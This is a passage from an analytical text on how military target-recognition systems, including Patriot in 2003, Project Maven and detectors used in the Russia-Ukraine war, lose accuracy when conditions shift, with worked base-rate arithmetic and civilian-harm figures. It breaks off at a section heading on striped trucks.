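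An army may not have time for this at the start of a war, and some weapons will abstain from attacks that would have been lawful and useful. But switching the detector off would leave the army with the same unreliable recognizer. Simpson did not think the test was a reason for the Air Force to give up on AI for target detection.

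## Patriot in Iraq in 2003: a classifier set for a different air war

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, classified targets using rules that engineers had written by hand, whereas Simpson's program had learned to recognize missiles from data. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot mistook two friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, and three airmen died. The inquiries that followed are the best evidence that a system without machine learning can also fail when conditions differ from what its designers expected.

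### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station in a truck and up to eight launchers. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track", and the control station classifies each track as unknown, friendly or hostile, according to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual. Several batteries report to a battalion command center, where an officer called the tactical director oversees them.

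The computer labeled a track as a particular kind of hostile missile if its flight profile (such as its speed, altitude and path) matched that missile's and it didn't reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. IFF equipment on the ground sends a radio signal to an aircraft, and a transponder on board replies with a code, but missiles don't reply. The public reports on the two shootdowns don't give the exact limits for the flight profile.

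Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Letting a warhead through would have been catastrophic, and few friendly objects would have been in the way at that altitude, whereas Patriot works lower down, where aircraft fly.

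Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His team's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Hawley writes that the Army trusted the mode too much after the war, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

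### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it on their screen marked as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight toward them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

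This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF's inquiry. The inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's descent met these criteria. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

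Broad criteria can catch most missiles in any theater with the same settings. They also produce more false alarms, which matter most where many friendly aircraft are flying. Tighter criteria would have relied on good intelligence about Iraq's weapons, and might have let through a missile that the intelligence had missed.

Both the Tornado and the Patriot battery had problems with their identification equipment. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the crew received no cockpit warning. The inquiry concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure on the Tornado might have disabled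 Mode 1 as well.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. According to the inquiry, a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as friendly.

The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defense. The inquiry judged those rules too weak to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. The Tornado crew had also followed their instructions, but the return procedure they were given did not account for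 where the Patriot batteries were.

US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. It concluded that the transponder's failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

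### The Navy F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so Patriot couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the interceptors fired in response destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot. There are two accounts of how this happened.

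The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relied on Central Command's summary of its investigation. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command center, which made the same error. Seconds later, another battery also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command center ordered two missiles to be launched. The summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile.

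In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false track of a missile that did not exist. The tactical director, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. The safeguard added after the first accident had failed because its users did not expect a launcher to fire when brought to ready.

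Accounts differ on whether anyone meant to launch, but the false track could explain why the two batteries' reports matched. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes how Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second report had the same cause as the first and should have added little confidence. The same problem arises when two neural networks agree because both have learned to recognize the same patch of ground.

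Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

### Nine missile attacks and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the war. Patriot did well in its main job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Board's task force counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

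But those nine engagements took place over 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries deployed had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust its software. This suited heavy missile attacks, but the task force found it a poor match for this war.

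The task force did not use the term, but this is prevalence shift, as when a classifier moves from a front line to ordinary traffic. How strong the evidence has to be before a crew fires also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let π be the share of tracks that are hostile, and let L be the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds that a track is hostile. Suppose a crew should fire only when those odds exceed k, a number that should be higher the worse it is to shoot down a friend than to let a missile through. The crew should then fire only if

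L > k(1 − π)/π

If half the tracks are hostile, L has to exceed k. If there are 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one, L has to exceed 4,000k, so the evidence must be 4,000 times as strong.

For example, suppose that one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer an IFF signal and that, independently, one in 100 flies like a missile. L is then 10,000 for a silent track that flies like a missile. In a heavy attack where half the tracks are hostile, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that such a track is a missile, so a crew trained for that attack would have good reason to trust the symbol on the screen. If there are 4,000 friendly tracks for each missile, the odds fall to 2.5 to 1, and more than a quarter of such tracks are friendly.

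These error rates are invented, and the ratio of sorties to missiles is only a rough guide to what each battery saw. Patriot's real error rate was very low, at two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, but those two killed three people. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so about 82% were against real missiles. That precision would look respectable in most of the laboratory tests described earlier.

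Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, but Iraq may not have fired any. The Iraqi weapons that Central Command listed for Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* were ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every track that Patriot labeled as one was a false alarm, however good its criteria were.

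The F/A-18 shootdown fits the pattern less well. If Hawley is right about the false track, the radar was producing signals that did not come from any real object, so the inputs had changed as well as the share of hostile tracks. The number of radars operating near each other may have made such signals more likely.

### How much the shift explains

Patriot had no training data, so "distribution shift" applies to it only by analogy. Its engineers relied instead on assumptions about which missiles a crew would face and how often. Nobody has published Patriot's error rates under the conditions it was designed for, so we can't measure how much accuracy it lost in Iraq. The case that these assumptions didn't fit the war there rests on the RAF inquiry's finding about the classification criteria and on the task force's figures.

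Both inquiries also found failures that would have been dangerous in any war. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado. The task force said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. It also found that Patriot, airborne warning aircraft and the Navy's air defenses weren't sharing and matching their tracks the way commanders tended to assume they were, which could leave a battery on its own. Distribution shift was therefore one of several causes, and it made the other failures more dangerous because each friendly flight was another chance for them to happen together.

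The danger was already known. *Machine Failing* cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who found that Patriot had been shown in operational testing to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the problem or include it in operator training. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about the automatic mode. A specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

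Because Patriot classified targets by written rules, the RAF inquiry could identify the criteria that the Tornado's descent had met and say how they should change. A neural network's reliance on background grass is much harder to find. But the readable rules helped only after the accident, because nobody had tightened them for Iraq beforehand.

The errors were easier to discover because the victims were allied aircrew rather than civilians. Their own forces knew the aircraft were missing, and the RAF inquiry had the wreckage, the flight data and witnesses from both countries, whereas investigators of civilian deaths often have none of these.

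### What changed afterwards

The RAF inquiry recommended closer coordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations there. The commander who reviewed the inquiry also called for an IFF check on every aircraft after takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations.

The American response during the war was more drastic. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred every battery from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain permission. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held that authority when he wrote in 2017.

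For the longer term, the task force recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the links between air defenses and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support them. It also suggested safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably could not have done much, because the faulty identification equipment left them little time or information to overrule the computer. It also argues that earlier feedback from crews could have shown the designers that the targeting algorithms had to be adaptable to the threats in each operating environment.

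The Army changed Patriot's software and displays and added more oversight of decisions to fire. It also began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teach them how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considers the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong perhaps the most important change. But the Army had not made training much longer, and he reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when crews faced unfamiliar situations.

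## Project Maven: from Somalia and Afghanistan to the Philippines and Ukraine

Project Maven, the Pentagon's main computer vision program, uses models that engineers can retrain, whereas nobody adjusted Patriot's rules for Iraq before the war there. The US military has moved these models from theater to theater since 2017. They mark vehicles, people and buildings in drone video and satellite images. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir, combines these marks with other intelligence and helps staff match targets to weapons. Every US combatant command now uses it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

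Maven's budget is secret, and the program has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Most of what outsiders know about its accuracy comes from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), a book based on more than 200 interviews, and from what she has said since. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) raises the possibility that insiders sometimes gave Manson a curated view. Many of her figures are unflattering to the program, so they probably aren't publicity, but there are no published test reports to check them against.

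### First trials in Somalia and Afghanistan

The Pentagon wanted Maven in the field by the end of 2017, and in December the team deployed its first algorithms at an airbase in Somalia that housed US special operations forces. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people and partly because a team member knew a commander there.

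The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), describes how the algorithms labeled clouds as flying school buses. They also marked far too much, and the marks flickered because the software examined each video frame separately and might detect an object in one but not the next. The analysts soon disconnected it. Maven then sent someone who understood their work and persuaded them to try again and to adjust how the marks looked. A solid blob over a man, unlike a box, could hide a weapon on his shoulder. The software became useful at times, but Kraus writes that more than half of its detections were still wrong.

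A change of theater probably doesn't explain these errors. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia itself. The models may simply have been poor. Their labels were also unreliable, since the first people to label the images were military volunteers who, Manson told The Wire China, worked inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures. A model learns some of the mistakes in its training labels, and mistakes in the test labels can cause its correct answers to be counted as errors.

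In Afghanistan in 2018, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. It improved, and *Point, click, destroy* reports a later success rate of 70% there.

### Jungle, snow and tanks without turrets

In the Philippines, the success rate of these models dropped to 30%. *Point, click, destroy* cites the change in background, since people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the models fell to "30 percent accuracy or lower" and that the objects were different too. The models may have learned to rely on the ground, as radar networks relied on the grass in MSTAR's images. But nobody has published an experiment that changes only the background in Maven's images, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the jungle rather than the unfamiliar objects.

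According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes Shabibi's investigation, Manson's book gives even lower figures: the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models failed again. They couldn't recognize objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Manson says everything trained in the desert or in the Philippines quickly failed, so training in a second theater had apparently done little to prepare the models for a third.

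They also had trouble with tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they couldn't assess whether a strike had destroyed its target. Software that mistakes a wreck for a working tank could put it back on the target list. A second strike would waste a missile and could kill people who had come to salvage parts.

### Retraining for Ukraine

The US military gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and sent them to the companies that supplied the algorithms. The companies retrained their models, and the scores began to recover. Manson doesn't give The Wire China a final score, but she says the process took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war.

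The work required many accurately labeled images, perhaps 10,000 to train a single algorithm, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Labeling remains a problem, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labeling alone. The images also need variety, since ten thousand pictures of one column on a winter road are little help in recognizing tanks under trees in July.

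By May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending Ukraine "points of interest", its euphemism for potential targets. Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. These figures measure how much the corps used Maven, but not how often Maven's output was correct before human review.

The military also cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine in 2021 and 2022. Dropping models that failed there was sensible, but choosing the best of so many can make the survivors look better than they are. Suppose that all 1,500 really had an accuracy of 30% and that testers tried each one on 100 independent images. Chance alone would spread their scores, with a standard deviation of

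√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

The best 24 would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true figure, so they would appear about 42% accurate. On new images they would fall back to 30%. Maven's algorithms surely differed more than this, and the public accounts don't explain how the military chose among them. The remedy is to test the chosen models again on images that weren't used to choose them.

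The corps kept updating its software after that. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback that the corps timed to match its exercises. Soldiers told her team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. In this case the users caught the failure themselves, and the algorithm still worked, only less well. A unit new to a theater may not know how well its software should work there.

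### Collecting images of Chinese ships before a war

In 2023, Maven began collecting peacetime images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, so that training wouldn't have to wait for a war over Taiwan. The Navy had been wiping the hard drives of its P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft after every mission until Maven's staff persuaded it to share the recordings. The team also added hundreds of thousands of inputs from sources including port cameras, infrared systems, warships, buoys and dhows.

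Maven later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Gen. Dan Caine, an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". A drone boat with a single camera can lose track of a ship when spray hits the lens. This is also covariate shift, since the ship itself hasn't changed. More pictures of destroyers in clear weather won't solve the problem, but a second camera might.

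People in the program told Manson that the military would accept more risk at sea because a missed shot hits water, whereas in a city it hits civilians. This reasoning applies when a weapon misses a correctly identified ship, but if the software marks a ferry or a fishing boat as a warship, an accurate weapon will hit it. Manson's book also describes an attack drone called Goalkeeper and an explosive-laden jet ski called Whiplash, both of which could find and attack targets on their own. Such a weapon could act on a false detection without an analyst seeing it first.

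### What the accuracy figures measure

In 2024, the press reported Pentagon figures of about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, with Maven falling below 30% in bad conditions. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), about the strike on a school in Minab, repeats the 60% as the share of objects that Maven can correctly identify. This figure and the earlier ones are worded differently and probably come from different tests, so they don't show that Maven fell from 70% to 30% and then recovered to 60%.

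| Setting | Reported figure | What it may measure |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Precision below 50% |
| Afghanistan | 70% "success rate" | Unclear |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Unclear, possibly the share of objects found |
| Ukraine, before retraining | "Detection scores" of 10% to 30% | The share of objects found, or a combined score such as mAP |
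| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometer | False alarms by area |
| Pentagon figures reported in 2024 | About 60% for Maven, 84% for analysts | Possibly the share of objects identified correctly |

An official who cites the software's accuracy could mean any of four figures. Suppose a test area contains 100 vehicles and the software marks 200 places, of which 60 are vehicles and 140 are rocks, trees and sheds. It identifies the right type for 48 of the 60 vehicles. The software has found 60% of the vehicles, but its precision, the share of its marks that are on vehicles, is 30%. It identified the type correctly for 80% of the vehicles it found, and its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, is 40%.

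The choice of measure affects what we should conclude about the Philippines. If the 70% and 30% are precision, the models might have made errors at exactly the same rates in both places. Precision of 70% means odds of 7 to 3 that a mark is right, and 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Targets that were rarer among the things the software looked at would be enough to cause this drop, if the odds of an object being a target fell by a factor of

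(7/3) / (3/7) ≈ 5.4

That would be prevalence shift, which training on pictures of jungle would not fix. But Manson's remark that the algorithms "couldn't recognize anything" there suggests that they were failing to detect objects, and training on new pictures should help with that.

If software detects a parked truck in 30% of video frames, and its chances in each frame are independent, it will detect the truck at least once in 30 frames more than 99.9% of the time. Real frames are too similar to be independent, but a test that counts trucks can still give a much higher score than one that counts frames. False alarms also build up over time, which may be partly why the flickering marks annoyed analysts in Somalia.

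*Point, click, destroy* gives a figure of ten incorrect detections per square kilometer, which is probably the most useful figure for someone planning a search. At that rate, searching 100 square kilometers would produce 1,000 incorrect marks. If the area contains 50 military vehicles and the software finds 30, only about 3% of its marks are right. Analysts who spent ten seconds on each mark would need almost three hours. That share would be much higher over a packed armored column and lower over quiet farmland. Some of the incorrect detections may be real military vehicles labeled as the wrong type, which is a less dangerous mistake than mistaking a tractor for one.

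The 84% for analysts looks like the human baseline that Maven lacked in its early years. Manson told The Wire China that the team found it hard to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because nobody had measured how well people did. A fair comparison would require both to examine the same images, with the same time limit and penalty for false alarms, and the public figures don't establish that they did. It would also help to know how the analysts did in the conditions that brought Maven below 30%, since snow and cloud make objects harder for people to see too.

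### People whom analysts missed

Maven's supporters object that an algorithm doesn't need to outperform an analyst to be useful. It can search far more territory than people can and flag places for them to check. During one raid in Somalia, Maven detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed. Manson described this as a breakthrough that changed some skeptics' minds.

In another case, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd in the video, 40 seconds after he had walked into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. In a strike with less time to spare, a 40-second delay could result in a civilian's death.

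If the analysts' 84% and Maven's 60% are shares of objects found, and their misses are independent, together they would miss about 6% (0.16 × 0.40) and find 94%. If Maven found only objects that analysts find anyway, the total would stay at 84%. The man in the bushes suggests some gain from combining them. But analysts may search less carefully where the software has marked nothing, and the total could then fall below 84%.

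The anecdotes leave out false alarms. Software that marks almost everything will mark the shepherd quickly, but it will also mark many bushes, so a tired analyst may ignore the correct mark. A better test would use many recordings of people near targets and count how often analysts notice the people in time, with and without Maven. Testers would have to repeat it in each theater, because a detector that finds a shepherd on bare ground may not find one under trees.

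Google left Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018. A US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, and one member of the Maven team claimed that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Better detection could save people a drone crew has not seen, but it does much less for people the crew has seen and mistaken for enemies.

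Human review also gets weaker as it gets faster. Kraus quotes an officer who described approving the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This habit saves time when most of the algorithm's marks are right, but it lets many errors through if precision has dropped in a new theater.

### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The commander on the ground then ordered an attack.

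Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, told NPR that he had been riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

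Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. If these accounts are right, the software detected something that people had overlooked, as its builders intended and as it had done with the man in the bushes. There was a vehicle, so the detection would count as correct in any of the tests above. The mistake would have been to treat it as a threat. A vehicle approaching a raid at night might carry reinforcements, but on a village road it might just as well carry farm workers.

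The Barisha strike therefore suggests that even accurate vehicle detection can endanger civilians if nobody has time to find out who is inside. It is weak evidence about distribution shift in Maven's models, and a more accurate detector would not have prevented the strike.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation also compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts:

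| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose to 3.2 times their earlier level. Most of that increase came from the number of strikes, since total deaths are the number of strikes multiplied by the average deaths per strike:

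79/25 ≈ (153/64) × (0.52/0.39) ≈ 2.4 × 1.3

Maven could have raised the first factor without making any recognition errors, because one of its aims was to find more targets faster. Worse recognition would show up in the second factor, which rose much less.

The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. The shares were one in 7 of 64 strikes, or about nine, and one in 5 of 153, or about 31. If strikes were independent and the true risk had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur roughly one time in four.

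US policy also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived in Somalia, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to Oladipo's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (2026), the new rules also let lower levels of command authorize strikes. Amnesty International linked the broader mandate to civilian deaths, including those of three men on November 12, 2017, before Maven arrived (The Intercept, 2019).

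The arrival date is also a poor measure of Maven's use. The analysts disconnected the software soon after it arrived, so some strikes in the "after" column took place while nobody was using it. If Maven eventually assisted one strike in ten, and the risk in the other nine stayed at 1 in 7, about 71% of the assisted strikes would have had to harm civilians for Maven alone to raise the overall share to 1 in 5. If it assisted half of all strikes, the figure would be about 26%, which is far more plausible. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so we don't know which scenario is closer to the truth.

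The casualty counts are disputed too. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 US Africa Command admitted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* later listed five deaths that the US had confirmed, while Airwars itself estimated 91 to 167 since 2007. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that it can be hard to tell who carried out a strike when several countries are fighting there. The US military's figures may be much lower partly because it rarely inspects the sites it has hit.

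The investigation acknowledges that other factors contributed and that secrecy makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role. It claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but that statement is not a measurement of harm or accuracy. If the first models did learn from Somali footage, even proof that they caused deaths in Somalia would not show that moving them to a new theater was to blame.

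Researchers could improve the comparison somewhat by using only strikes after March 2017, so that the looser rules applied both before and after Maven arrived, but this would leave few strikes from before its arrival. A much better study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in similar places, and would check whether commanders had used it mainly for harder cases. This would require records of what the software marked and whether anyone acted on it.

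Records of whether AI was used in a strike may not always exist. In February 2024, US forces carried out 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in one night, and one killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, a Russian-language report, says that an American official had described using Maven to help choose targets for the operation. The military later conceded that a strike had probably killed al-Rawi, but said it could not tell whether it had used AI in that strike.

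## Changed armor, decoys and disguise in the Russia-Ukraine war

An enemy army adapts to the models used against it, unlike the jungle and snow in which Maven's models lost accuracy. In the Russia-Ukraine war, both sides have welded, hung and painted so much onto their vehicles that photographs from 2021 can be a poor guide to how those vehicles now look from a drone.

Changes meant to defeat recognition software are harder to keep up with through retraining than changes made for other reasons. Crews who weld a cage over a tank to stop drones will keep it as long as it works, so engineers have time to collect pictures of caged tanks and retrain the software. An army that paints its trucks to confuse the software has a reason to repaint them as soon as engineers retrain it to recognize them.

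### What each change hides

| Change | What a recognizer loses | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cage or shed welded over a tank | The outline of the turret and hull, and often part of the barrel | Protection against drones, with harder recognition as a side effect |
| Camouflage net or branches | Edges, corners and contrast with the ground | Concealment from people and software |
| Thermal cover | The heat of the engine and exhaust | Concealment from thermal cameras |
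| Inflatable or wooden decoy | Nothing on real vehicles, but it may mark the decoy as one | Drawing enemy fire |
| Tires on a bomber | The outline and heat pattern of the wings | Disputed |
| Striped paint on a truck | Familiar colors, textures and markings | Confusing drones, according to Russian bloggers |

Some of these purposes overlap, since a net can hide a gun and also catch a drone.

Russia has painted outlines of bombers on an airfield, but Ukraine has used more decoys, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). A missile that hits a plywood decoy launcher is wasted, but the strike endangers civilians only if they are near the decoy.

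Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defense ministry, the country's targeting software can tell decoys from real equipment by their shape, surface texture and heat. The ministry is describing its own side's weapon, and its claim is not a test result. Heat also does little to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, because both have warm engines.

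### A test on camouflaged vehicles

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organization, measured how much accuracy a detector loses to camouflage. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on seven of these types, using 190 photographs without camouflage and 303 with it.

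They then tried to recover the lost performance without training the detector on real camouflaged vehicles. They used an image generator, Qwen, to add camouflage to some of the training photographs. For comparison, they also tried laying black bars across the photographs. The scores below are mAP.

| Test vehicles | Original training images | With Qwen's images added | With black bars added |
|---|---|---|---|
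| No camouflage | 86.6% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| All camouflage | 56.8% | 69.9% | 62.6% |
| Foliage | 54.1% | 74.2% | 58.6% |
| Nets | 60.4% | 74.8% | 68.5% |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4% | 70.9% | 71.2% |

Camouflage lowered the score by about 30 points, and Qwen's images restored about 13 of them. The black bars restored nearly 6, so part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

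Multi-spectral covers, designed to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor, had less effect because they change a vehicle's surface more than its shape. Qwen also generated poor images of them. Stein and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images and used more of its output in training, which raised the score on these covers to 79.8%. But the score on all camouflaged vehicles was 64.9%, lower than without fine-tuning.

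The main difficulty was telling one military vehicle from another, because six of the seven types share features such as tracks, a turret and a barrel. Mistaking a howitzer for a tank isn't wrongful targeting. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles remained clearly visible. A drone's camera is much farther away, and at that distance the same net might hide the vehicle altogether.

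All 15 types were military, so the test can't show whether the repair would make the detector mark more civilian vehicles as military. Some of Qwen's images showed military vehicles covered in hay. Testers would need to check how such a detector classifies a trailer full of hay bales before anyone used it over farmland.

Larger general-purpose models may still need training on military images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* concluded that training on military scenes was crucial even for detectors pretrained on larger datasets.

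### Fewer than half of the targets

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more" because they are camouflaged. The article gives no data for this estimate, which seems to describe the share of targets the software can find or lock on to, not the share of its detections that are correct. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open.

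His estimate is compatible with the much higher success rates that other developers advertise. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarizing a Forbes article, reported a claim that AI-equipped drones hit 80% of their targets. A Ukrainian drone commander whose unit had tried such a system called the results inconclusive and said the target had to stand out clearly from its background. If software can lock on to half of all targets and hits 80% of those, it hits 40% of all targets.

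A drone that misses a camouflaged truck hasn't harmed a civilian, but camouflage can still increase the civilian share of what the software marks. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, 100 were military, and the classifier marked 95 of them along with 198 civilian vehicles. If camouflage cuts the 95 to 45 and nothing else changes, precision falls from 32% to

45 / (45 + 198) ≈ 19%

This happens because soldiers hide their vehicles and civilians generally don't.

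### Tires on bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed tires on the wings of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 airbase. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tires might break up the aircraft's heat pattern and so confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones, but said the tactic's effectiveness was unknown. Others thought the tires might physically protect the aircraft from drones. A Russian Telegram channel posted a picture of a tire-covered Su-34 jet without explaining the tires' purpose, according to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*.

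In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tires on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She was giving an example of what defeats computer vision, and she cited no evidence of Russia's intent in her published remarks. The War Zone nevertheless took them as official confirmation that Russia was using the tires to confuse missiles. That is a plausible purpose, perhaps the most likely one, but nobody has documented it.

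### Striped trucks and how long a model stays current

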